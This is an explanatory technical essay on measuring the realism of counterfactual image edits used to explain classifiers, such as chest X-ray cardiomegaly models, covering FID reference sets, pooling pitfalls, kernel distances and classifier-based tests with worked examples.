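# Testing whether counterfactual image edits look like real data

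## Edited images as explanations, and why they should look like real data

An image classifier assigns an image a probability for each of several labels. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute these probabilities from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision from those numbers. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ to change the output, without examining the network's internals. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions about people in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it if the income were £45,000.

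An image classifier's decision can be explained with an edited version of the image. Suppose a classifier that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays gives one patient's X-ray a probability of 0.9. A second program, the explainer, alters the X-ray until the same classifier gives 0.1, which counts as "normal". If the heart has become narrower and the rest of the picture has stayed the same, a doctor comparing the two images has some reason to think that the classifier responds to the width of the heart. If a pacemaker has vanished instead, the classifier may be responding to the pacemaker rather than to the heart.

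The X-ray at the start is the query image, x. The classifier output, f(x), is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class in question, here 0.9. The altered X-ray is a counterfactual edit, x′, a version of the query image changed so that the classifier gives it a different, chosen output. In *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on 198,000 real X-rays. They then edited images with an output above 0.8 to move the output towards 0, and images with an output below 0.2 to move it towards 1.

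### Counterfactual and adversarial edits

The obvious way to find an edit is to search for the smallest change that works. Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ · (f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

where t is the wanted output, d is a distance between the two inputs, and λ is a weight that the search raises until f(x′) comes close enough to t. With a loan application, which has a handful of entries, this tends to give sensible answers once someone has chosen d with care. An X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 entries, and there the search finds a cheap way out. It can make each pixel very slightly brighter or darker, whichever pushes the output the right way, and the thousands of tiny pushes add up. The output falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while the heart on the screen is exactly as wide as before.

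An adversarial edit is a change too small or too meaningless for a person to interpret that still changes the classifier's output. Computer scientists had studied such edits as a security problem for years before Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (2020) makes the same point formally. Counterfactual and adversarial methods both search for the input closest to x that the classifier puts in another class. This leaves open why one result explains something and the other does not.

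Researchers differ on what separates a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) bases the distinction partly on the reader, since only the explanation has to be understandable to a person. In *Clarity* (2024), Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues base it on the image, requiring a counterfactual edit to look to people like a realistic example of the new class. Realism is much easier to measure than understandability, which probably explains the attention it gets. The two criteria don't always agree, as some edits below will show.

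### The data manifold

Nearly every possible arrangement of 65,536 grey values looks like static. The very small fraction that could be somebody's chest X-ray is the data manifold for chest X-rays. *xGEMs* (2018) illustrates the idea with a parabola in a plane. Each point in the plane can be thought of as a two-pixel image, with all real images on the parabola and a straight line as the classifier's boundary. An adversarial search takes the shortest route to the line and may end up far from the parabola, where no real image lies. A search restricted to the parabola follows it until it crosses the line, so every point along the way is a realistic image.

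Later work makes this a condition of the search. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form, which selects the image nearest to x among all images on the manifold that flip the decision.

One reason edited images should look like real data is that the classifier learned from real X-rays and will be used on real X-rays in hospitals. Its output on anything else is extrapolation. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) raises this objection to a related family of explanations, which splice together pixels from different images and record the classifier's output. The paper says the splices run the model outside its "domain of validity" and describes the result as garbage in, garbage out. Researchers also often test which pixels matter by removing them and measuring how the output changes.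 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a finding by Hooker and colleagues that the strangeness of the damaged image can account for the entire change. If someone blacks out the heart in an X-ray, the output may drop because the heart mattered, or because the classifier was never trained on an X-ray with a black hole in it.

How a classifier responds to strange inputs is as much a fact about it as how it responds to ordinary ones, and someone worried about tampering needs to know it. But the doctor wants to know what in images like this one changes the output. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2020) accordingly argue in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* that an explanation should depend on the data as well as the classifier.

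The other reason is that an edit can flip the classifier's decision without teaching the viewer anything. *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2021) shows an edited image with patches of pixels missing. The classifier still gives it the wanted label, but nobody could tell why from the picture.

To stay near the manifold, explainers rely on generative models, which are networks trained to produce images like those in a training set. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. An encoder compresses the query image into a short code, and the generator turns that code and the target classifier output into the edited image. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To edit an image with one, the explainer adds noise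 until some of the image's detail is gone, then removes the noise step by step while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the target output.

Most early work used GANs. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes GANs as often unstable to train and diffusion models as the current standard. Researchers still use X-rays as a test. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a chest X-ray task in which the classifier's decision depends on a pacemaker and the edit should remove the pacemaker.

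A generative model makes adversarial edits rarer but doesn't rule them out. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) finds that ordinary adversarial examples almost always leave the manifold, but it also constructs others that stay on it. Bender and colleagues explain how an explainer can produce these by accident. A classifier's output has small local fluctuations along the manifold too, and a search for the nearest flip may stop at one of them, where the change reveals little about how the classifier behaves more broadly. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) reports such collapses, on and off the manifold, in several existing methods. Its evidence is a set of example images, presented alongside a rival method, so it shows that the collapse happens but not how often.

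### Four properties, and the word "validity"

It follows that one can ask at least four separate things of an edit.

- **Realism** is how far edited images resemble real ones, singly or as a set. Some papers call it plausibility or data consistency.
- **Flip rate** is the share of edits that change the classifier's decision as intended.
- **Minimality** is whether an edit changes no more than the change of output requires. "Proximity" is a common name for a close relative, the plain distance between the edit and the query image.
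- **Faithfulness** is whether the features an edit changes are those the classifier uses.

An explainer can easily achieve some of these without the rest. If it returns a healthy stranger's X-ray, the image is perfectly realistic and the decision flips, but everything has changed at once and the doctor can't tell which difference mattered. If it returns the query image unchanged, the image is still perfectly realistic, but the decision doesn't flip. If the classifier reacts only to the pacemaker, an explainer that fades the pacemaker a little and narrows the heart a lot will flip the decision with a believable image, but the doctor will draw the wrong conclusion.

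In a 2022 study, Singla and colleagues compared their own explainer with CycleGAN, a GAN method that translates images between two groups without using the classifier. For cardiomegaly, 91% of their explainer's edits met their test for flipping the classifier's decision, compared with 43% of CycleGAN's. Yet CycleGAN scored far better on realism. By the distance measure they used, their explainer's edits were 2.4 to 4.3 times as far from real images as CycleGAN's. Part of that lead arose because the comparison set consisted of the same X-rays from which the edits started, which favors an explainer that changes little. The 12 radiology residents in the study also preferred the visual quality of CycleGAN's pictures. But some of those pictures were identical to the query image, and only the edits from Singla and colleagues' explainer improved the residents' understanding of the classifier significantly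 over no explanation. The test with residents was small, using only six X-rays, though its result is in the expected direction.

Bender and colleagues point out that minimizing the change in pixels often produces faint changes spread over unrelated places, and that a person learns more from a clear change to a single feature. For the X-ray, a heart border that has visibly moved would be more informative than a grey haze over the whole chest, even if the haze changed the pixel values less.

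In papers on counterfactual edits, "validity" means only that the decision flipped, not that the explanation is correct, so an adversarial edit is fully valid. Papers also define a flip differently. In the 2022 study, an edit counts only if the output moves by more than 0.8, so an X-ray that goes from 0.85 to 0.10 fails although its label has changed. Zeng and colleagues instead stop editing once the probability of the target class reaches a set threshold. Comparing flip rates across papers without first checking these definitions would be a mistake.

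### The three requirements of 2020

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* gave an early, clear statement of what an explainer should do. Singla and colleagues write the explainer as a function I(x, δ), where x is a query image and δ is the desired shift in the classifier output (−0.8 in their running example). They set three requirements for this function.

1. **Data consistency.** The edit I(x, δ) lies on the data manifold, so it looks realistic beside other images.
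2. **Compatibility with the classifier.** The output shifts by the amount requested: f(I(x, δ)) ≈ f(x) + δ.
3. **Self-consistency.** Undoing the edit restores the query image, I(I(x, δ), −δ) = x, and a shift of zero changes nothing, I(x, 0) = x.

Each requirement becomes a term in the loss that the explainer minimises during training. The term for data consistency comes from a GAN's discriminator. The output range from 0 to 1 is divided into equal bins, and the generator receives the number of the bin to aim for.

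Compatibility requires the explainer to change the output gradually as well as flip it, so that a doctor can lower it from 0.9 in small steps and watch the image change. Self-consistency protects the patient's identity, because an edit that discards the shape of the ribs can't be reversed. But it is weaker than minimality. For example, an explainer that lightens the bones whenever it moves towards "normal" and darkens them whenever it moves back is perfectly self-consistent but still changes something irrelevant. The three requirements don't include faithfulness, so an explainer could meet them all and still change the wrong feature, as long as the right one changed with it.

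The 2022 study kept the three requirements but tightened the last one, because a GAN fed by an encoder tends to lose small or unusual details. Singla and colleagues added a loss that penalises the explainer for losing anatomical outlines and foreign objects. When a detector had found a pacemaker in the original X-ray, it also found one in the edited version 52% of the time, compared with 40% with an ordinary pixel loss. The detector was right only about 80% of the time, so some of the missing pacemakers may be detector errors. Still, pacemakers disappear in so many edits that a doctor who sees one disappear can't conclude that the classifier was relying on it.

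### The check, and what stands in for the manifold

The usual check on data consistency compares a set of edited images with a set of real ones. Researchers take X-rays that the explainer has edited into a given range of classifier output, say below 0.2, and real X-rays whose output falls in the same range, so that edited "normal" images are compared with real "normal" ones. A feature network, which is a neural network, turns each image into a list of numbers. Researchers then measure the distance between the two sets of lists, most often with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares their means and covariances, and judge whether it is larger than they would expect between two sets of real images.

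The manifold itself doesn't appear in this procedure because nobody has ever observed it. Hospitals have only a finite number of X-rays, so any method that claims to measure distance from the manifold is using a substitute. In a GAN, the substitute is the discriminator's output. Theobald and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. Thiagarajan and colleagues, who assume no access to the training data, train a second network alongside the classifier to predict the classifier's errors, and treat a high predicted error as a sign that an image is off the manifold.

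These substitutes can be poor. For photographs of faces, the 2018 paper *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* built its manifold from a learned generative model, and it reports that the model's quality clearly limited the results. Substitutes can also contradict each other. REVISE, a method from 2019, searches only among images that a generative model can produce, so its edits are on the manifold as that model defines it. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* classes every REVISE edit among its examples as off the manifold. Using a generative model to keep edits realistic therefore adds another model whose validity somebody has to verify, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes.

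The check on sets of images has the same weakness, but in its feature network. It uses the network's representations of a sample of real X-rays as a substitute for the manifold. If the network represents a sharp lung border and a slightly smeared one identically, an explainer can smear every border it edits without changing the distance.

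## Which real images to compare with

The real images in this check form the reference set. The distance formula accepts any two sets of images, so researchers can compare edited "normal" X-rays with X-rays in general, with X-rays that have an equally low classifier output, or with the same patients' X-rays before the edit. These comparisons measure different things, but papers report all of them as FID.

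### Matching real images by classifier output

An output-matched comparison uses real images whose classifier outputs fall in the same range as those of the edits. The steps for the cardiomegaly classifier are as follows.

1. Take real X-rays that neither the classifier nor the explainer has trained on, and run the classifier on each of them.
2. Sort these X-rays by output, for example into one group below 0.1 and another at 0.9 or above.
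3. Edit the query images, run the classifier on every edit, and sort the edits into the same ranges by the output they actually receive. If the explainer aimed for 0.05 but the classifier gives 0.4, the edit doesn't go into the low group.
4. Within each range, pass both sets through the feature network and compute the distance between them.

When an edit lowers the model's output for an X-ray from 0.95 to 0.05, the edited image is compared with real X-rays that have very low outputs, and its original is not among them. But an edit that hardly changes the output stays in the same range as its original. If the query images also serve as the reference set, that edit is compared with its own original and looks realistic just because it resembles it.

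Although medical datasets usually come with labels, it is better to compare edited "normal" X-rays with real X-rays that get low classifier outputs than with those labelled normal. Classifiers make mistakes, and an explanation should cover those too. Suppose the classifier misses enlarged hearts whenever the X-ray is a little too dark. An explainer that lowers the output by darkening the picture has found a real flaw in the classifier. Real dark X-rays with large hearts also get low outputs, so the low-output group contains real counterparts to these edits. Sorting by label would move those counterparts to the "enlarged" group, and the edits would look out of place among the labelled normals.

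Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, deliberately look for such edits. Their explainer, DiVE, tries to change the classifier's decision without changing the attribute it is supposed to detect. In one of their examples, the classifier's decision about a bald man flips, although he still looks bald to a human viewer. His edited image could be compared with real images labelled bald or with real images the classifier classifies as not bald. The second group is the better comparison because the explanation is about the classifier.

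In 2020, Singla and colleagues trained a smile classifier on photographs in which everyone who smiled was a man. When they edited faces to raise its output, a separate gender classifier labelled 52% of the results male, compared with only 18% when they edited faces to lower it. Real photographs that get a high output from such a classifier are presumably mostly of men, so the edits resemble them. Photographs labelled "smiling" in an ordinary collection include plenty of women, so comparing the edits with those would penalize an explainer for correctly exposing the bias.

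Labels are also usually yes or no, whereas an explainer can aim for an output of 0.4, and no label corresponds to that.

Matching by output builds the classifier's errors into the reference set. A small distance in the low group means that the edits resemble X-rays to which the classifier gives a low output, whether or not those patients are healthy. Matching by label would be better for someone who wants pictures of healthy hearts for teaching.

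### How pooling can hide an adversarial edit

Suppose one number from the feature network tracks the width of the heart. Among real X-rays, this number has mean 0 for those with low outputs and mean 2 for those with high outputs. The variance is 1 in both groups, and the groups are the same size. An explainer then makes adversarial edits in both directions that flip every decision without changing the width of any heart.

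For a single feature, the squared Fréchet distance is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. We first compare all the edits together with all the real X-rays together. The real X-rays have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, of which 1 comes from the spread within each group and 1 from the gap between the groups. The edits have the same mean and variance because no heart has changed. The distance is therefore 0, the best possible score, even though the edits are useless as explanations.

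Now we match by output, comparing high-output edits with real high-output X-rays. The edits started as low-output X-rays, so their mean is still 0, while the real X-rays have mean 2. The squared distance is (0 − 2)² + (1 − 1)² = 4. In the low-output group, it is also (2 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 4.

Pooling can even give a worse explainer a better score. If a better explainer moves every heart halfway to the other group's average, its edits have mean 1 and variance 1. The matched distance correctly falls from 4 to 1 in each group, but the pooled distance rises from 0 to (√2 − 1)², about 0.17, because the edited hearts are now less varied than the pooled real ones. An explainer that moves the hearts all the way to the other group's average scores 0 on both distances.

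The matched comparison works only if the feature network responds strongly enough to heart width. If the network's number for heart width shifted by 0.2 between the groups instead of 2, the matched distance for the adversarial edits would be 0.04, too small to notice among thousands of other features in the calculation. If the network doesn't respond to heart width at all, the adversarial edits pass the matched comparison as easily as the pooled one.

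The 4 in this example is also the distance between the two groups of real X-rays, because an adversarial edit has the heart width of a real X-ray from the wrong group. It would therefore make sense to report the distance between real low-output and real high-output images beside every output-matched score. If an explainer's score is no better than this distance, it gives no evidence that the explainer has brought the images closer to their target group.

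When the two real groups hardly differ, the comparison can't detect much. An extreme case is a classifier with random weights, which *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) includes among its seven classifiers. The edits for this classifier were small and had a low FID, although a separately trained classifier put almost 20% of them in the new class. Output matching probably wouldn't have raised the FID much, because a random classifier hasn't been trained to sort images by anything a viewer would recognise.

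### The protocols of 2020 and 2021

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla and colleagues computed separate scores for two output ranges. The "present" group contains real and edited images with an output of at least 0.9, and the "absent" group contains those with an output below 0.1. A third score, "overall", covers all real and edited images, whatever their output. The faces come from CelebA, which has 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the X-rays come from CheXpert, which has 224,000. Singla and colleagues compared their method with xGEM, which edits images with a variational autoencoder and comes from the 2018 paper with the parabola.

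| Classifier | Explainer | Present | Absent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 2020 method | 46.9 | 56.3 | 35.8 |
| Smiling | xGEM | 111.0 | 112.9 | 106.3 |
| Young | 2020 method | 67.6 | 74.4 | 53.4 |
| Young | xGEM | 115.2 | 170.3 | 117.9 |
| Enlarged heart | 2020 method | 82.9 | 84.8 | 58.1 |
| Enlarged heart | xGEM | 368.6 | 394.6 | 326.3 |

Lower scores are better, and xGEM does worse in every comparison, by a factor of more than four on X-rays. Singla and colleagues attribute this to blur, a well-known weakness of variational autoencoders. A gap that large would probably show up with any sensible reference set.

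The 2020 method's overall score is lower than both of its group scores for all three classifiers, and for four more (beard, makeup, black hair and bangs) in the paper's appendix. For heavy makeup, the group scores are 64.9 and 98.2, but the overall score is 39.2. The cancellation in the heart example may explain part of this, since edits that stop halfway score 1 in each group but 0.17 together. The overall set also includes edits meant to change the output only slightly, which therefore stay close to real photographs. It also contains more images, which by itself lowers FID. The paper doesn't give the number of images in each group, so these causes can't be separated.

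The choice between pooled and matched scores can change which explainer scores better. In one experiment on a classifier of young and old faces, Singla and colleagues varied the weight of the discriminator, the part of the training that pushes edits to look real. Raising the weight from 1 to 100 improved the overall FID from 53.4 to 44.3, but worsened the scores for "present" (from 67.5 to 71.6) and "absent" (from 74.4 to 80.6). A researcher who looked only at the overall scores would pick the heavier weight. That would also be a poor choice because a face recognition network matched only 18% of the edits to the original person, down from 72%. However, the changes in the group scores are small and the paper reports no repeated runs, so they could be due to chance.

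The 2020 tables don't give the distance between the real groups, so a reader can't tell whether the score of 82.9 for enlarged hearts is better or worse than that of untouched X-rays from the opposite group. By these scores, the 2020 edits are still much closer to real images than xGEM's are.

For the 2021 preprint of their larger X-ray study, Singla and colleagues controlled the number of real images more carefully. They divided the outputs from 0 to 1 into ten bins of width 0.1 and sampled held-out X-rays so that each bin contained 700 to 1,000. They then computed FID separately for outputs below 0.2 and above 0.8. Each group covered two bins, so it had 1,400 to 2,000 real X-rays. For cardiomegaly, their explainer's FID was 166 in the low group and 137 in the high group. The corresponding FIDs were 146 and 122 for fluid around the lungs, and 149 and 102 for fluid in the lungs.

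These values for cardiomegaly are well above those of 2020, but the explainer had not necessarily become worse. Two FIDs are comparable only if their reference sets are, and these X-rays came from a different dataset, MIMIC-CXR. The output ranges were also twice as wide, and the explainer itself had changed.

Rodríguez and colleagues adopted the 2020 grouping for DiVE, counting outputs above 0.9 as "present" and below 0.1 as "absent". For smiling, DiVE scored 30.6 for "present" and 33.6 for "absent", against 46.9 and 56.3 for Singla and colleagues' explainer. Rodríguez and colleagues use the scores as evidence of "proximity", closeness to the query image, whereas Singla and colleagues had used them as evidence of data consistency. Data consistency is the right reading when the reference set is matched by output. A flipped edit's original is in the other group, so a low score can't show that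 the edit stayed close to it.

### Thin ranges

Classifiers often give most images an output near 0 or 1, and for a rare disease nearly all outputs may be near 0. Out of 10,000 held-out X-rays, perhaps 200 get an output above 0.9, and fewer get one between 0.4 and 0.5. FID is higher for small sets even when both sets are real, so when an output range contains few real images, the edits in that range look worse than they are.

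Equal bins, as in the 2021 study, prevent one range from having far more images than another. However, researchers have to discard most of the images from the crowded ranges, and the reference set as a whole no longer has the mix of outputs a hospital would see. This matters little for comparisons within a range, but it does matter for an overall score, because the real images contain far more borderline cases than a random sample would.

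Widening the ranges can also provide enough images, but it makes the match looser. In a group for outputs below 0.2, most real X-rays might have outputs near 0.01 while most edits have outputs near 0.18, because the explainer stops once the output falls below 0.2. If hearts are slightly wider at 0.18 than at 0.01, the distance will include that difference even when every edit is flawless. A simple precaution, if there are enough real images, is to sample them so that their outputs have the same distribution within the range as those of the edits.

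### Scoring only the edits that flipped

Sorting edits by the output they actually receive can exclude those that miss their target. Suppose an explainer edits 100 X-rays to bring their output below 0.1, and 40 get there. The matched comparison in the low group uses only those 40. If the other 60 end up around 0.5, they belong to neither extreme group, so the result doesn't reflect how realistic they look. Sorting by the requested output would include them, but an edit with an output of 0.5 would then count against realism merely because it missed its target. It seems better to measure unrealistic edits and missed targets separately, and publish the flip rate next to the FID.

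Failed edits can also improve the score. In the earlier example, where heart width has mean 0 or 2, suppose the explainer flips only half of the X-rays, adversarially, and returns the other half unchanged. The high group then contains equal numbers of flipped edits with mean 0 and unchanged high-output X-rays with mean 2. Together they have mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared distance to the real high-output X-rays is 1 + 0.17 = 1.17, which is better than the 4 the explainer gets by flipping every X-ray.

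Counting only edits that changed the decision closes this loophole, because it excludes the untouched X-rays, which returns the distance to 4. Rodríguez and colleagues do this for their overall score, but in the same table they reprint the 2020 paper's overall scores, which covered every edit, including those that didn't change the decision. Their stated lead of 6.3 points for smiling therefore comes from comparing two different quantities. The conclusion that DiVE's edits are closer to real photographs probably still holds, because its lead is larger in the "present" and "absent" groups, at 16.3 and 22.7 points, and the definitions agree there.

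In the 2020 paper, Singla and colleagues removed the term in the training loss that penalises edits for missing the requested output. Edits on the young/old task then scored as more realistic, with FID improving from 53.4 to 44.9 overall and from 74.4 to 66.2 for "absent". The face recognition network now matched 99.4% of the edits to the original person, as one would expect if the edits stayed close to their originals. This fits the heart example, although one can't tell from the scores alone how many of those edits stayed in their starting range.

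### Other reference sets

The heart example also shows what happens with other reference sets. This time the explainers edit only low-output X-rays to make their outputs high. The table gives the squared Fréchet distance for three explainers. The first leaves the heart width unchanged, the second moves it halfway to the high-output average, and the third moves it all the way.

| Reference set | Width unchanged | Moved halfway | Moved all the way |
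|---|---|---|---|
| Real high-output X-rays | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All real X-rays | 1.17 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Real low-output X-rays | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| The query images | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Only the reference set in the top row ranks the three explainers correctly. With all real X-rays as the reference set, the explainer that stops halfway ranks first, because the average of all real X-rays lies halfway between the groups. With either of the last two reference sets, the adversarial explainer ranks first.

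**All real images.** *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder for Visual Counterfactuals* (2021) compares 2,048 edited faces with 2,048 other photographs from the CelebA test set, without sorting them by the classifier's output. The comparison set therefore excludes the edits' own originals. A low FID means that the edits look like celebrity photographs in general, so the test can detect blur or distorted faces. It doesn't show that an edit meant to change the classifier's decision about a person's sex looks like real photographs for which the classifier makes that new decision.

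Researchers can also compare the edits with real images of the target class, which the edits are supposed to enter, and separately with real images of the source class, which they came from. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) supports using the target class, because it defines a plausible edit as one that is probable among images of that class and not just among images in general. If "class" means the true label, this comparison has the weakness described above for misclassified images. If it means the classifier's decision, this is an output-matched comparison with very wide ranges.

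The distance to the source class measures how far the edits have moved from where they started. Adversarial edits are typically close to the source class and far from the target class. A good explainer produces the reverse pattern, but so does one that returns a different patient's X-ray from the target class, because neither distance accounts for which edit belongs to which query image.

**The query images.** *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes measuring realism by the FID between the original images and their edited versions, but warns that this is significantly biased when an edit changes only a few pixels. An explainer that returned every image unchanged would get an FID of exactly 0. Split FID compares the edits of one half of the data with the originals of the other half, which removes the direct match between an edit and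 its original. It doesn't sort by output, so in the heart example an explainer that changes nothing would still do very well.

Comparing edited images with the query images is almost useless for measuring realism, but it does measure how much an explainer has edited. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) uses FID in this way and treats neither high nor low values as better. A high value may come from a thorough edit or a clumsy one, and a low value from a precise edit or an adversarial one.

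*Bilateral Asymmetry Guided Counterfactual Generating Network for Mammogram Classification* (2020) makes several of these comparisons. Its network takes the features of a breast with a lesion and generates what they would be without the lesion. The reference features come from the patient's other breast. The mean FID between the lesion features and the reference features was 56.15, which provides a baseline for interpreting the other distances. The generated features were 27.04 from the reference features, about half the baseline, and 25.42 from the original lesion features.

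The study also repeated the comparison with the starting features after cutting out the areas with lesions. The distance dropped from 25.42 to 0.60, so nearly all of the change was in the lesions.

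## How the distance between two sets of images is measured

In the heart example, each X-ray had one number, so comparing two sets required only the average and standard deviation of each. A feature network produces thousands of numbers per image, many of which rise and fall together. FID extends the same calculation to all of them.

### The FID formula

FID's feature network is Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of animals and everyday objects. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) describes the usual procedure. Every image, real or edited, goes through the network, whose second-to-last layer returns 2,048 numbers. FID then fits a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, to each set and computes the distance between the two Gaussians:

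FID = ‖μᵣ − μₑ‖² + tr(Σᵣ + Σₑ − 2(ΣᵣΣₑ)^½)

The subscript r stands for the real images and e for the edited ones. μᵣ lists the average of each feature over the real images, so the first term adds up the squared differences between averages. Σᵣ is the covariance matrix, with 2,048 rows and columns. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the features, and the other entries show how each pair of features varies together. tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The power ½ means the matrix square root, which gives ΣᵣΣₑ when multiplied by itself. The second term is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal.

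If a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among the real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 among the edits, the first term is (0 − 1)² = 1. The second is 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1, which equals (1 − 2)², the squared difference between the standard deviations. The total is 2.

This total is a squared distance, and papers report it without taking the square root. A score four times as high therefore means only twice the distance, so xGEM's edited X-rays were a little over twice as far from the real ones as the 2020 method's were.

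The covariances matter when features vary together. Suppose heart width and chest width both have mean 0 and variance 1, and that they have a correlation of 0.9 among real X-rays, since bigger people have bigger hearts. An explainer that ignores chest width might produce edits with the same means and variances but no correlation. Comparing each feature separately would give a distance of 0, but the full formula gives 4 − 2(√1.9 + √0.1), or about 0.61.

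FID can't detect any difference that leaves the means and covariances equal. *Generative AI in Vision* (2024) lists Gaussian features as an assumption of the method, but real features need not be Gaussian. If real heart widths follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and an explainer produces only the widths −1 and +1, equally often, the distance is exactly 0, even though a radiologist looking through the edits would quickly notice the difference.

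Rare faults also have almost no effect on the averages. Suppose one edit in a hundred has a defect that shifts a feature by three standard deviations, and the other 99 are perfect. The mean moves by 0.03 and the standard deviation by about 0.04, which adds less than 0.003 to the score.

### Kernel distances

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't reduce the sets to means and covariances. It uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that says how similar two images' features are, and compares the similarities within each set with those between the sets:

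MMD² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(e, e′)] − 2E[k(r, e)]

The first term is the average similarity between two randomly chosen real images, the second between two edited images, and the third between a real image and an edited one. If the two sets have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is 0.

The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, MMD is 0 only if the two distributions of features are identical. For the explainer with two heart widths and σ = 1, the three averages are 0.577, 0.568 and 0.551, so MMD² is about 0.044. With enough images, even this small value would be distinguishable from chance.

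The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is an MMD on Inception features with a polynomial kernel, usually (a·b/2048 + 1)³. Because the kernel is a third power, KID compares averages, squares and products, and third powers, but no higher powers. It can therefore detect a lopsided distribution that FID misses. It still gives 0 for the two heart widths, because their distribution and the bell curve are both symmetric.

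*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024) proposed CMMD, which changes both the kernel and the network. It applies a Gaussian kernel to features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. Changing both makes it hard to attribute an improvement to either one. For counterfactual edits, the network probably matters more, since no kernel can detect a difference that the features don't capture.

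### Precision and recall

A single distance doesn't tell a reader whether the edits look wrong or merely look too much alike. Precision and recall for image sets separate these faults. The usual version draws a sphere around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour, often with k = 3. Precision is the share of edits that lie in at least one of these spheres:

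precision = (number of edits e with ‖e − r‖ ≤ dₖ(r) for some real r) / (number of edits)

where dₖ(r) is the radius of the sphere around r. Recall swaps the roles. It draws the spheres around the edits and counts the real images inside them. An explainer that gives every patient the same textbook heart may have high precision but will have low recall.

An explainer can have low recall even when its edits are good. If all the query images come from elderly patients, good edits will also show elderly patients, and images of young people in the reference set will lie outside every sphere.

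Precision also has a weakness that matters for adversarial edits. It measures whether real images like the edits exist, but not how common they are. In the heart example, adversarial edits that raise the output keep a mean heart width of 0, while the real high-output X-rays have a mean of 2. A thousand of these real X-rays would still include a few narrow hearts, down to a width of about −1.2. Roughly nine in ten adversarial edits would therefore lie within the range of the real ones, and precision would be high even though the squared Fréchet distance is 4. A single real image far from all the others makes this weakness worse, because its sphere is very large.

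The position paper *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (Räisä et al., 2025) reports that every metric of this family failed some simple sanity checks on data with known faults. A precision near 1 is therefore weak evidence of realism, although a precision near 0 is still a reason to look at the images.

### A classifier that tries to spot the edits

Another approach trains a new classifier to tell real images from edited ones and measures its accuracy on images it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of both, guessing gives 50%. The best accuracy that any classifier could reach is

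½ + ½ · TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A trained classifier may fall short of this optimum. An accuracy well above 50% on enough new images proves that a difference exists, but an accuracy of 50% means only that this classifier found none.

Pooling hides adversarial edits from this classifier, as it does from FID. In the heart example, a classifier given only heart width can't exceed 50% accuracy on the pooled images. Within the high-output range, it can reach at most 84%, by calling every heart narrower than 1 an edit.

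Training a network to tell the two sets of images apart avoids relying on Inception. Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) added such a classifier in *DISSECT* for this reason. Their explainer produces several series of edits for each image, so that each reason for a classifier's decision gets its own explanation. They tested it on celebrity photographs and two sets of computer-drawn images, 3D Shapes, which shows coloured objects in a room, and SynthDerm, which imitates skin lesions. They argued that FID suits data resembling ImageNet, which neither synthetic set does. They trained the new classifier after the explainer was finished. A GAN's own discriminator would be a poor test of realism, since the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real.

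Ghandeharioun and colleagues used up to 10,000 images for each explainer, three quarters for training the classifier and the rest for testing it. On 3D Shapes, the classifier recognised the output of methods based on variational autoencoders with 95% to 100% accuracy. Its accuracy was 49% for DISSECT and 50% for the 2020 method of Singla and colleagues. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that these two methods produce images indistinguishable from real ones.

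That conclusion is too strong. In both cases the classifier's precision and recall (in the ordinary classification sense) were also 0. Together with an accuracy of 50%, this means it put practically every image in the same class. There may have been nothing for it to learn, or its training may have failed.

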